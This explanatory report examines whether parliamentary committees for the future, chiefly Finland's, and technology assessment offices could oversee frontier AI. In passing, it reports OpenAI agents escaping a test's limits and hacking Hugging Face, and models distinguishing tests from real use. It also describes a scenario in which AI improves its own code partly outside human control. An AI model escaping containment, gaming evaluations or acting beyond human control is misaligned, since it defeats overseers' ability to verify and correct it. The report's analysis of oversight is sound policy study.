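# Parliamentary committees for the future and technology assessment offices as overseers of frontier AI

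## What overseeing frontier AI asks of a legislature

A committee for the future is a standing committee of elected members that studies long-term change, whereas an ordinary committee follows a single policy field such as health or defence. Finland's parliament has had one since 1993. A technology assessment office is a permanent staff of experts, inside a parliament or attached to it, who study new technologies on its behalf. The US Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), from 1972 until Congress withdrew its funding in 1995, and many European parliaments have one today. The experts can find the weak point in a company's safety report, but only elected members can question a minister in public, move an amendment or vote, and few members are scientists.

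Legislatures began setting up committees for the future and technology assessment offices long before today's AI existed. In the autumn of 2026, American commentators, including Moran (2026) in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* and the Federation of American Scientists in *I Want My OTA* (2026), made AI their main reason for wanting OTA back. They complain that Congress learns about AI largely from the companies that sell it. The same complaint applies well beyond Washington, as does the question of whether a standing body could give a legislature its own means of scrutinising the most capable AI systems.

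### Frontier AI, and why outsiders see little of it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those that a developer has built but not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, so a program that only reads X-rays does not qualify. Any list of frontier models soon goes out of date as developers build more capable ones.

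A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, hold most of the information a legislator would want about these models. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the firms that build most of the advanced models have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Most other parliaments are in the same position. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, research and journalism, but they have none of these sources for a model that only the developer's own staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026) conclude in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that governments cannot reliably determine which in-house systems exist, what they can do or whether anyone follows the stated safety rules. Companies have strong commercial reasons to use their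 most capable models in-house, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, so governments may be unable to see the systems that matter most. What outsiders do learn also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that between early 2025 and early 2026, AI agents went from reliably finishing coding tasks that take a human programmer under ten minutes to finishing ones that take about half an hour. Over the same period, it became more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which makes a clean test result less informative.

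Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

### Oversight and the activities close to it

Parliamentary oversight means finding out what government and regulated companies do, questioning them and holding them to account. A letter from September 2026 is a simple example. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what the government made of the incident, what reporting requirements applied to it, and whether voluntary commitments from the companies were still enough. Onwurah gave the minister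 two weeks to reply and said that the letter and the reply would both be made public. The exchange did not change any law, but publishing it meant that people could see whether the minister answered.

Lawmaking means writing and passing the rules. In July 2026 a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set up a national framework for developing and deploying the most advanced models, as MLex reported in *US House lawmakers introduce law to establish oversight of advanced AI* (2026). Regulation means applying such rules to companies day by day, and legislatures usually hand this work to an agency. Under California's SB 53, a September 2025 law that Kwon and Casper analyse, frontier developers must report serious incidents to state officials within 15 days and regularly file summaries of the risks from their in-house use of models.

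Foresight is the systematic study of several possible futures to inform decisions rather than predict one outcome. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe paths AI could take up to 2030. Progress may stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Technology assessment gives decision-makers a study of a technology's likely effects on society and the policy options. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), Austria's parliament commissioned an assessment from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, whose November 2024 report warned of modified malicious code and of personalised fraud with generative AI.

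Foresight and technology assessment can inform parliamentary oversight, but they are not oversight themselves. A parliament may receive an excellent study of AI fraud and never question a minister or a company about it. A government's own testing body does not provide parliamentary oversight either. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, employs specialists to test frontier models, but it belongs to the executive. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held a hearing on AI in October 2026, the witness list for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) included the institute's director alongside two senior civil servants.

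### Who writes the laws

How much a legislature needs to know depends partly on who drafts its bills. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, ministries draft most of them, with help from civil servants and the government's own experts. In the US, Congress does the drafting. Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, draws this contrast in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congressional staff prepare bills, and lawyers employed by Congress put them into legal form. Stan (2026) reported in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that some staff now draft with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the lawyers complain that fixing those drafts takes longer than writing a bill themselves.

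Ignorance therefore does different damage in the two systems. A British MP who does not understand frontier AI may wave through a ministry's text, or attack the wrong clause of it. An American representative in the same position has to produce the text, and if nobody in the building can, somebody outside will offer to. (Lobbyists for AI companies have already circulated draft bills, according to the Federation of American Scientists.)

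Committees also differ in what they can produce. A congressional committee can turn its findings into a bill, while a select committee in Westminster makes recommendations to which the government must reply. After the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026, ministers had two months to respond. In such a system the executive knows more than the legislature, and AI may widen that gap. Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which supports parliaments abroad, argues in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process* that executives tend to adopt AI early, while legislatures fall behind in their ability to examine what the executive has adopted. That argument is more about governments' use of AI tools than the oversight of developers, but legislatures are short of staff and skills for both.

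### The argument for a standing body

The case for futures committees and technology assessment offices as overseers of frontier AI has six premises.

1. Legislatures now depend on governments and companies for what they know of frontier AI.
2. A standing body can give them expertise of their own.
3. That body can obtain the evidence that matters.
4. It can stay independent.
5. It can report in time.
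6. Legislators will act on what it reports.

If all six premises hold, these bodies can provide independent oversight of frontier AI. If one fails, the effect depends on which one. A body that cannot get evidence from inside the companies may still help legislators understand what the companies publish. If legislators ignore a body's findings, its reports serve only as a record.

Premise 1 has the widest support, and people disagree about it mainly in degree. On premise 2, even sympathisers have limited expectations. Kosar tells Transformer that a congressional office would attract people who know far more than the average legislator, but not people at the cutting edge of AI. Others doubt that the body should be permanent. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, agrees that Congress is unprepared but wants a bipartisan commission of public and private members,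 modelled on those that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, arguing that a commission can build consensus fast.

Premise 3, on evidence, is probably the hardest to establish. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework. If the government's specialist institute has no right to see a model before release, an office of parliamentary researchers is unlikely to see one without a new law. Premise 4, on independence, is open to doubt because someone has to fund the body and appoint its staff. Premise 5, on timeliness, is also open to doubt because careful studies take months, and new generations of models arrive within months too. On premise 6, Kosar points out that Congress could fund its own experts at whatever level it chose but does not seem to want to.

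### How far legislatures depend on others

Counts of AI bills show how much the workload has grown. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted fewer than 200 in US state legislatures in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. For 2026, Transformer gives 1,346 bills across 48 states, while *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, gives more than 1,500 across 45. These totals depend heavily on which bills are included. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only 210 for 2025 because it included only bills that could affect private-sector development and deployment. The National Conference of State Legislatures, whose figures appear in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), found 589 private-sector bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. Still, both MultiState's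 broad count and the conference's narrower one rose at least sixfold in two years.

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. By May of that year, the Inter-Parliamentary Union had recorded parliamentary action on AI in 68 countries. Bill counts are only a rough measure of work on frontier AI, however. Engine reports that state lawmakers turned in 2026 towards narrow rules for particular products and uses, such as chatbots, and many of these bills barely concern frontier models. The counts show that legislators must often make decisions about AI, but not where they get their information.

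Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains congressional staff in AI policy, told Transformer that staff now come to him saying, "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI," with no further direction. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap where Congress lacks technical literacy. In its case for a new Office of Technology Assessment, the Federation of American Scientists quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, as saying that "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress".

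The most detailed British account is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and estimated that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI; most of these had tried a chatbot for a simple task. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and several MPs said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. The account comes from one campaigner, covers only people who had agreed to a briefing, and predates the incidents of 2026. Its point about staff numbers is more reliable, since an office of four people has nobody to spare for AI whatever its member thinks of the subject. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *IPU brings parliaments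 into the heart of global AI talks* (2026) records that speakers at meetings in Geneva in July 2026 also said many parliaments, especially in the Global South, need stronger technical advice and research support.

Lawmakers' own use of AI is weaker evidence, though it got more attention. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors, including the chairs of the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees, said they had rarely or never used AI. Representative Frank Pallone replied that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. He has a point, at least about frontier AI, because using a public chatbot for an hour a day would not show a senator what a company's unreleased model can do.

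The dependence is greatest for unreleased models, because the government also lacks facts about them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the AI Security Institute's work rests on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents, so Parliament relies on a government that itself relies on the companies. In the United States, a coalition of campaign groups told the Senate in September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that lawmakers have no "meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The signatories were asking for binding rules and had reason to describe the situation as bleak, but Kwon and Casper reach much the same view from the texts of the laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both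 cover in-house use and require confidential summaries of risk, but neither requires the underlying test data or provides for independent verification.

Legislators do have other sources of information. Of the eleven witnesses at the October hearing in Westminster, four spoke for AI companies and three for the government. The other four, from outside both groups, formed the opening panel. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes them as former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Members put the panel's evidence to the companies the same afternoon. Legislators can also draw on public scientific literature, including the report by Bengio and colleagues, which more than 100 experts helped to shape. Premise 1 is therefore too strong if taken literally. But former employees have first-hand knowledge only from before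 they left, and outside scientists are also short of data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of shared views among AI researchers, recommends that policymakers establish reporting by frontier developers so that research can proceed.

Legislators face two shortages in overseeing frontier AI. They lack people with the time and training to make sense of what is already public, and a modest permanent staff could do much to fix that. They also lack facts that only the developers hold, and they can get those only with a legal power to demand them or a company's consent, however expert their staff.

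## Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's Committee for the Future is the oldest committee of its kind, and several other parliaments have followed its example since 2010, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments* (2025). The committee publishes its reports and the minutes of its meetings, and political scientists have interviewed its members since the 1990s. Finland is therefore the first place to look for evidence on whether a committee of elected members can help a legislature oversee frontier AI.

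### Origins

Two members of parliament with academic backgrounds, Eero Paloheimo of the Greens and Martti Tiuri of the conservative National Coalition, wanted parliament to look beyond the next election. David Arter's *The Model for Parliaments in the Future* (2000) describes how Paloheimo lobbied colleagues individually for five years. By 1992, 167 of the 200 members had signed a bill requiring every new government to present its long-term plans to parliament. The constitutional committee rejected the bill, partly because it found it strange for a government to report on the years after its own term. Parliament settled on a compromise that did not change the constitution, and the government submitted its first report on the future in autumn 1993, during the worst recession Finland had known. Parliament created a special committee to respond to the report.

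The founders chose this task with some care. *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) reports, based on interviews, that an official government document gave the new committee standing it would otherwise have lacked, while the subject was too broad to start a dispute over jurisdiction with the committees that handled bills.

Parliament took longer to accept the committee as permanent. It let the committee lapse after the 1995 election and revived it in February 1996 with the added task of technology assessment. In December 1999, the constitutional committee voted 13 to 4 against making it permanent, but the full parliament overruled that vote by 96 to 73. Arter records that an experienced member had already warned a newcomer against joining because it was "a bit of a hoo-ha committee". Other opponents thought that every committee should consider the future, and that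 a separate one would take the subject away from the rest.

### Members, powers and resources

Parliament appoints the committee's 17 members for four years, in proportion to the size of the party groups. Fifteen members and one substitute, from eight groups, took part in the final stage of its 2026 report. The chair, Anna Kontula of the Left Alliance, and the deputy chair, Timo Harakka of the Social Democrats, both come from opposition parties. On the Parliament of Finland's web page *Committee for the Future*, the committee describes itself as a think tank for futures, science and technology policy and names the Prime Minister as its counterpart in the cabinet, whereas other committees deal with the minister for their field.

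When Arter surveyed the committee's members in January 2000, all of them also sat on at least one ordinary committee, and they spent an average of 6.3 hours a week on this one. Koskimaa and Raunio found that it had a staff of four, which is normal for a Finnish committee, and a research budget of around 70,000 euros a year, about enough to employ one researcher. With these resources, the committee has to serve as both a forum for politicians and the body responsible for assessing new technology, roles that many parliaments assign to separate bodies.

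The committee does not examine bills or the budget. It can send other committees written statements on matters they are handling, but it rarely uses these to influence legislation. Koskimaa and Raunio found that only one of the 82 statements it issued between 2000 and 2018 dealt with a bill. The rest concerned government reports, budgets and assessments. It averaged 4.3 statements a year, while Finnish committees as a whole averaged 19.6 between 2009 and 2017.

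The committee works on what it calls its own projects instead of bills. At the start of each term, members spend about six months hearing experts and agreeing on a work plan, then form small groups to run the projects. The committee produced 76 publications between 2000 and 2018, on subjects from nanotechnology to municipal democracy, and often paid outside experts to write the longer ones. No minister can stop it from taking up a subject, but it has no special right to obtain evidence from a company. Its only formal means of making a government act is a resolution attached to its reply to the Future Report.

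### One Future Report, from the government to the resolutions

Each Finnish government sends parliament a Future Report on the country's long-term prospects, now in two parts. The first part of the current report (VNS 7/2025) looks ahead to 2045. Civil servants from all the ministries wrote it together. They identified 26 drivers of change and 14 critical uncertainties, one of which is technological upheaval, and built four scenarios: a world of cooperation, a world of tech giants, a world of blocs and a crumbling world. They added "wild cards", such as the break-up of Russia or the end of the World Wide Web. They do not expect any of the scenarios to come true as written, and one chapter lists measures that would make sense in all four.

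Parliament gave the report to the Committee for the Future and invited 16 other committees to comment by 1 March 2026. The committee's reply, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (Parliament of Finland, 2026), lists seven that did, including those for defence, education, the environment and employment. The committees for transport and communications, for the economy and for oversight of the intelligence services were among the nine that did not, though all three might have had something to contribute on AI.

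The committee then heard experts in two rounds. In the autumn of 2025 it asked them to assess the quality of the government's foresight work. They considered the work systematic and of high quality, but said it was hard to use for setting priorities because it was too general and gave no probabilities. Several also thought the civil servants had described radical technological change without working out how it would affect the scenarios or policy. The committee agreed, and wrote that the social effects of such change could fall entirely outside the report's scope.

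After the first round the members picked seven themes for the spring of 2026. AI's threats and opportunities were one. The others included the Arctic, the changing world order and the long-term effects of ecological crisis. The committee adopted its reply on 22 April, with eight resolutions for parliament to address to the government. In shortened form, they ask the government to:

1. keep producing two future reports per term but reverse their order, so that the broad analysis is ready about a year before an election and the report on a chosen theme comes at the start of the new term;
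2. use dialogues with civil society groups to test the reports against everyday life;
3. raise preparedness for the challenges that AI creates, and for uncertainty and continuous crises in general;
4. look across sectors for opportunities that support resilience and new kinds of business;
5. secure Finland's competitiveness in skills, in the use of new technology and in sustainable growth led by innovation;
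6. adapt food supply and other critical functions to different ecological crises, and keep working to resolve those crises;
7. promote the participation of children and young people;
8. advance a law on responsibility towards future generations.

Only the third resolution mentions AI, and the fifth is the only other one that mentions technology. The first specifies what the government must produce and when, and the eighth is a request for a law. The AI resolution, by contrast, gives no ministry a task and sets no deadline, and a government could satisfy it with almost any programme nominally about AI. It does not mention the developers of frontier models, or any tests or reports the government should demand from them.

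The full parliament debated the reply for about an hour on 27 May 2026. The minutes, the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), contain speeches by nine people, at least six of them committee members. Aino-Kaisa Pekonen of the Left Alliance remarked that foreign parliaments found the committee fascinating, yet very few members had come to the chamber, and Harakka called out that quality made up for quantity.

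Prime Minister Petteri Orpo did attend, and he supported the new order of the reports. He said that such a background paper would have been very valuable when he was negotiating his government programme. He thought the law on future generations was at least worth investigating. He did not mention AI. Parliament then approved the committee's resolutions.

Once parliament approves the resolutions, they become its instructions to the government. According to Koskimaa and Raunio, the government must account for them in its annual reports, and they stay in force until the committee closes them, even after an election. This is formally a proper and unusually long-lasting instrument of parliamentary oversight, but it works unevenly. Krista Mikkonen, a Green member of the committee, told the chamber that when the committee asked ministries what they had done about its earlier resolutions, some did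 not know the resolutions existed. Part of the trouble is that resolutions worded around very broad themes spread the duty over several ministries. A 2007 evaluation by the Prime Minister's Office had already found such resolutions hard to carry out and monitor.

### Ranking technologies since 2013

The committee's work on AI began well before the current wave of public interest. Its best-known product is a ranking of 100 radical technologies, which it has published in three full editions. Open data and big data ranked first in 2013. A 2016 update was the first of the committee's reports to use the term "artificial intelligence". In the 2018 edition, neural networks and deep learning, the methods behind today's frontier models, ranked first. Researchers and technology firms had already been using deep learning for years, but the ranking was early for a parliament, appearing more than four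 years before ChatGPT was released.

The committee calls its method the Radical Technology Inquirer. Assessors consider how far each of the 100 technologies could change the way people create value in each of 20 functions of society over the following 20 years, which makes 2,000 pairings. Deep learning, for example, could change transport a great deal because a network that recognises what a camera sees helps to make driverless vehicles possible. In health care, a network that finds warning signs in patients' records could shift effort from treatment to prevention. After considering the other functions, an assessor judges the technology's overall reach. A better battery might change transport just as much but would do little for schools or courts, so it would probably rank lower.

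This way of scoring favours technologies that are widely used, so AI unsurprisingly does well. A high rank means that a technology could bring about large changes, for good or ill, but it does not measure danger. Each entry covers a whole class of technology, so the ranking cannot help a legislator judge a particular model or the company that built it. The committee uses the ranking mainly to look for opportunities. Ville Vähämäki of the Finns Party, who has worked on the rankings from the start, told the chamber that a small country cannot win by size, and that the inquiry helps Finland choose where to put scarce resources.

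In 2022 the committee published a survey of AI applications, finished just before generative AI reached the general public. That year it also published an account of a session with an application built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Such a session can show members what a conversation with a model is like, but little about what the model can do, since a chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence.

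The next large study, in 2025, was on humanoid robots. The committee used AI to help apply the Radical Technology Inquirer, and concluded that robots able to talk with people and learn by themselves would begin to spread beyond manufacturing within five to ten years. The committee released its third full ranking, also produced with AI assistance, on the morning of the May 2026 debate. The top three, which it had already announced in April, were worldwide broadband, AI systems made up of several cooperating agents, and trustworthy AI systems. The committee wrote that all three would make AI a larger part of how society works.

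The second and third of these are close to the concerns of people who study frontier AI. Developers now sell agents that work in teams, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system is trustworthy. The committee has been good at telling parliament which technologies deserve attention, but less successful at getting parliament to consider them. Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees praised the quality of the committee's long reports, but many said that few members had time to read them and that the reports were hard to connect to parliament's other work.

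### The AI hearing of February 2026

The committee held its hearing on the threats and opportunities of AI on 25 February 2026. The minutes, the Parliament of Finland's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026), record an 80-minute meeting with other business also on the agenda. Four members answered the roll call, too few for a quorum. The hearing went ahead anyway, and ten members attended at least part of it.

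The three witnesses were Juhani Eronen of the National Cyber Security Centre; Heidi Hanhijärvi of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, which studies hostile acts short of war; and Anna-Mari Wallenberg of the University of Helsinki. The National Emergency Supply Agency and CRITICAL, a research project on young people's critical reading, sent written statements on AI.

Much of the discussion with these witnesses concerned manipulation. In its reply to the Future Report, the committee summarised what it had heard about deepfakes, floods of worthless AI-generated text that bury useful information, and chatbots that can persuade a voter to change candidate in a short, polite conversation. Experts also described "large behavioural models", which predict how groups of people will react and so help propagandists choose a message. They thought it possible that someone had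 already fed language models large amounts of material serving Russian and Chinese interests. They saw defensive uses as well, such as detecting disinformation campaigns early.

A second group of findings, closer to frontier AI, concerns agents, meaning AI systems that can act with some independence. Experts told the committee that an agent's safety depends on how much freedom, memory and access to other systems its makers give it. They also said the law does not make clear whether the manufacturer, the firm that built the agent into a service, or the user is responsible for a decision the agent takes alone. One contributor offered a scenario for 2035 in which a few large suppliers provide the AI behind hundreds of processes, so that one supplier's faulty update could disrupt many sectors on the same day. In the same scenario, AI systems write, test and improve their own code, partly without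 direct human control. The contributor took AI's continued progress as given and saw the main uncertainty as whether the transition would be orderly or would leave some actors permanently behind.

The committee also asked an expert for a statement on young people's jobs. The expert reported a 16 per cent fall in early-career employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI, but no such effect in Finland or Denmark, possibly because Finnish firms have been slower to adopt it.

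The committee concluded from this that AI's capabilities were changing from month to month, that the upheaval resembled the arrival of the internet but was moving faster, and that new problems would soon replace many of those that seemed pressing. It expected a geopolitical race to make international agreements on risk hard to reach. These conclusions are sensible, but an attentive newspaper reader could have reached most of them. The material on agents and self-improving systems would have supported more pointed questions, such as what developers already know about these systems and what they tell the Finnish government, but the resolutions included none.

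The choice of witnesses is part of the explanation. The committee heard nearly 60 people in person over the two rounds, but its list includes nobody from a company that develops frontier models or an organisation that evaluates them. At the Westminster hearing of October 2026, by contrast, companies, former employees and the director of the government's testing institute all gave evidence on one day. The Finnish committee does have contact with the international debate, since Harakka had represented it at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi the week before and reported on the trip at the same meeting. It could also have invited a developer to answer questions voluntarily. But it had set out to learn how AI might change Finnish society over 25 years. A cyber security expert and a university researcher were reasonable witnesses for that purpose, though checking whether a particular company's safety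 claims are true would require different ones.

### What researchers have found about its influence

Arter made the first attempt to find out whether the committee has any effect. In January 2000, just after the vote on permanence, he sent a questionnaire to all 17 members, and 12 (70.6 per cent) replied. He also interviewed ten current or former members, the committee's secretary, some outside MPs and officials in the cabinet office. Of those who answered, 73 per cent (eight of eleven) thought the committee very or reasonably successful in bringing a long-term perspective to parliament's decisions, and nearly 82 per cent (nine of eleven) thought the same of its efforts to stimulate public debate. The members were judging their own committee, and Arter notes that outsiders would doubtless have given different answers. Half the members who responded thought that colleagues saw the committee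 as having low status, and none thought that colleagues saw it as having high status.

Tarja Filatov, then the deputy chair, told Arter that "the committee itself has not done so much", but that its members had contributed significantly elsewhere. Twenty years later, Koskimaa and Raunio reached a similar conclusion from 14 interviews and the committee's documents, finding that its influence was largely indirect. For example, a member who learns about an environmental problem there can use that knowledge on the finance committee. Interviewees also named reports, including one on digital education, whose ideas later appeared in government programmes.

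Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the time of the study had served on the committee. Juha Sipilä, a member from 2011 to 2014, became prime minister in 2015 and started policies on themes he had worked on in the committee. Jyrki Katainen, who chaired it from 2003 to 2007 and led the government from 2011, said that two terms there had significantly affected his political priorities. It is easy to read too much into the four-out-of-six figure, because parties may send promising people to the committee, or ambitious people may ask to join, and some of them would have become prime minister without it. The two men's own accounts are better evidence of its influence, though Katainen gave his at the committee's anniversary ball.

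In a later article, Koskimaa and Raunio (2024, *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*) describe three mechanisms by which such a committee could influence policy. They drew on 18 interviews from 2019 to 2021 and state that they did not measure the effect on policy.

The first mechanism is a wider network. A government's foresight unit tends to consult the same institutes, on topics that suit the government. A committee that controls its own agenda adds opposition politicians and a broader range of researchers, businesses and campaign groups, who can work with it without choosing a political side. In Finland these outsiders also provide expertise that the committee could not afford to buy. Members then take what they learn to their other posts.

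The second mechanism is accountability. The government has to submit its Future Report, so elected members can question it, criticise its quality and ask for changes. This gives ministers a reason to take an interest in work they might otherwise leave to officials. The third mechanism is public participation. Because the committee is not tied to the legislative timetable, it can try methods that an ordinary committee would not risk. In 2013, for example, it used an online platform to collect citizens' ideas for a law on off-road traffic.

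The second mechanism is the closest to parliamentary oversight, and it worked to a degree in the 2026 cycle, when the committee publicly concluded that the government had not thought through radical technological change. But the mechanism covers only what the government writes about the future. It would cover frontier AI if a Future Report had to explain, for example, what the government knows about the most capable models and how it knows this. The committee could press for such a chapter, since it has influenced the reports' themes before, but the government decides what to include.

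The best quantitative evidence comes from Hanretty and Koskimaa's *A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (2025). They measured how much members talked about the future in plenary speeches, and compared the same people before, during and after they served on the committee. Committee members spoke roughly one more future-focused sentence in every 300 than non-members did. The difference was statistically significant, and they call it modest. If a five-minute speech contains about 30 sentences, the difference amounts to one extra sentence in ten speeches.

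This design compares politicians with themselves before and after they joined the committee, which largely removes any difference that arises because the committee attracts people already preoccupied with the future. The result is therefore better evidence that membership changes behaviour than the list of prime ministers. Some of the effect could still arise because members present and defend the committee's reports in plenary, as most of the speakers did in May 2026, and those speeches are bound to be about the future. The measure also does not distinguish shrewd questions about AI from platitudes about future generations. It does not show whether speeches affect legislation, and it misses anything that members do in other committees, in their party groups or in office, which is where Koskimaa and Raunio place most of the influence. The committee's real effect could therefore be larger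 or smaller than the measured one.

### Is it a talking shop?

Critics could fairly argue that the committee produces little more than talk, since it made one statement on a bill in 19 years, ministries were unaware of the resolutions, and a debate was thinly attended. Koskimaa and Raunio themselves write that the committee can be seen as a "harmless sideshow", and that its harmlessness helps explain why it has survived.

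Defenders answer that the committee was meant to work without bills. Kyösti Karjula, a Centre Party member, argued in the 1999 debate that permanent committees spend their time on bills prepared by civil servants, and that parliament needed a place to decide for itself which questions mattered. Without a government text to defend or attack, members do not have to follow a party line. Arter reports that they also argued with experts face to face in hearings, as in an academic seminar, whereas members of other Finnish committees of the time asked the experts a few questions and began the real discussion after the experts had gone.

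Consensus is a habit that the committee formed after its first report and could lose. Harakka told parliament in May 2026 that the committee had not voted once in 32 years, and that its unanimity gave it influence. But Arter counted almost 200 votes on the first report, in 1994, along with six dissenting statements, and the members settled a passage on development aid and family planning by tossing a coin.

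The habit has a drawback, which the AI resolution illustrates. Sixteen politicians from eight groups could agree that Finland should be better prepared for AI, but it is hard to think of a party that would object. Koskimaa and Raunio describe the trade-off. If the committee takes up contested, topical matters, its members will split between government and opposition, and it will become like any other committee. If it avoids them, it risks going almost unnoticed. Overseeing frontier AI requires asking ministers and companies unwelcome questions, so a committee that took it on would have to accept more conflict.

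The Finnish experience supports only a limited form of premise 2, that a standing body can give legislators expertise of their own. Members from most parties learned to treat AI as a serious long-term issue earlier than politicians in many other countries. But with a staff of four and an 80-minute hearing, they have not gained the technical knowledge needed to examine a developer's claims.

Reformers have suggested ways to connect such a committee more closely to lawmaking. The political theorist Simon Caney would have it scrutinise every policy initiative before parliament, and Koskimaa and Raunio discuss routine statements on the long-term consequences of government bills. Either change would require more staff and bring in the party conflict that the Finnish members have tried to keep out. Harakka told the chamber that all the political groups on the committee were jointly drafting the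 proposed law on future generations for parliament to adopt. Members can evidently move from discussion to legislation when they agree on something specific, but their 2026 resolutions contain nothing that specific about AI.

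## Futures committees and AI committees in other parliaments

In the early 2000s, Finland still had the only parliamentary committee for the future. By 2023, ten national parliaments had such a committee or a similar body, according to *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, a comparative study published that year. Eight of these bodies were committees and two were research centres. The study counted only bodies that directly involve elected members and exist to study long-term change, which excluded technology assessment offices. It used a 2020 survey of all 192 national legislatures and, because only 16 per cent replied, a review of every parliament's website.

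In *Parliamentary Committees for the Future*, Aceituno (2025) counts at least 14 active bodies, more than the 2023 study. Much of the difference comes from a broader definition, which includes the Scottish Parliament's futures forum and an informal all-party group at Westminster. Paraguay also created a commission in 2022. In South Korea, Aceituno records a parliamentary commission founded in 2020, whereas the 2023 study found only a research institute, a substitute for the committee that members and the finance ministry had opposed. According to Aceituno, every other body in the 2023 study was still active in July 2025.

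### How the model changed as it spread

Parliaments that admired Finland's committee could copy the committee itself more easily than the arrangements around it, especially the government's duty to send parliament a Future Report. The table shows the nine bodies outside Finland as the 2023 study describes them.

| Parliament | Since | Who belongs to it | Tasks and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile (Senate) | 2012 | 5 senators | Hears scientists; holds a yearly Congress of the Future with the government and the Academy of Sciences |
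| Brazil (Senate) | 2013 | 11 senators | Public hearings, reports and bulletins |
| Austria (upper house) | 2015 | 16 members | Reports, mainly on technology and innovation |
| Estonia | 2017 | Research centre; members of parliament join its steering groups | Scenarios; contributes to the government's long-term strategies |
| South Korea | 2018 | Research institute of senior researchers | Studies; the Speaker appoints its president and approves its budget |
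| Iceland | 2018, inside parliament since 2021 | 11 members | Gives opinions when other committees ask; receives no bills |
| Philippines (Senate) | 2019 | 15 senators | Temporary; covers the UN's 2030 development goals and "futures thinking" |
| Lithuania | 2020 | 19 members | May submit proposals to the full parliament; helps prepare the national strategy to 2050 |
| Uruguay | 2021 | 15 members from both chambers | Meets an advisory group monthly; prepares scenarios |

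The members of these bodies largely choose their own subjects, and party discipline is weak, as in Finland. In Iceland, the posts of chair and vice-chair alternate between government and opposition every year. The bodies differ more in how they deal with the government. Brazil's senators have no equivalent of the Finnish Future Report to answer, so they talk to the government mainly in hearings. In Lithuania, the committee works with the government on the national strategy. This gives members some influence over the text, but it also means they help write a document that parliament would ordinarily scrutinise. In Uruguay, parliament itself presents a report on the future each September.

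A committee that receives no regular report from the government lacks the part of the Finnish model closest to parliamentary oversight. It can still educate its members, though it may not reach many others. In Estonia, about a third of members of parliament take part in the Foresight Centre's steering groups, but only around a tenth take an active interest in its work.

Chile's committee has achieved the most in law and administration. Its members were behind the creation of a science ministry in 2018. Aceituno writes that futures committees study emerging subjects such as the misuse of AI and the protection of brain data, and that Chile has already legislated on several of these subjects through its committee. A committee of five senators can therefore do more than hold seminars. As Aceituno describes it, none of this legislation concerns what developers of frontier models must disclose.

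### Why some of these bodies closed

*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* argues that a futures body can have direct political influence or a long life, but probably not both. Established committees and parties tolerate a body that produces reports but oppose one that interferes with their work. Germany's Bundestag has twice rejected a futures committee because existing committees feared a "supercommittee" that could override them.

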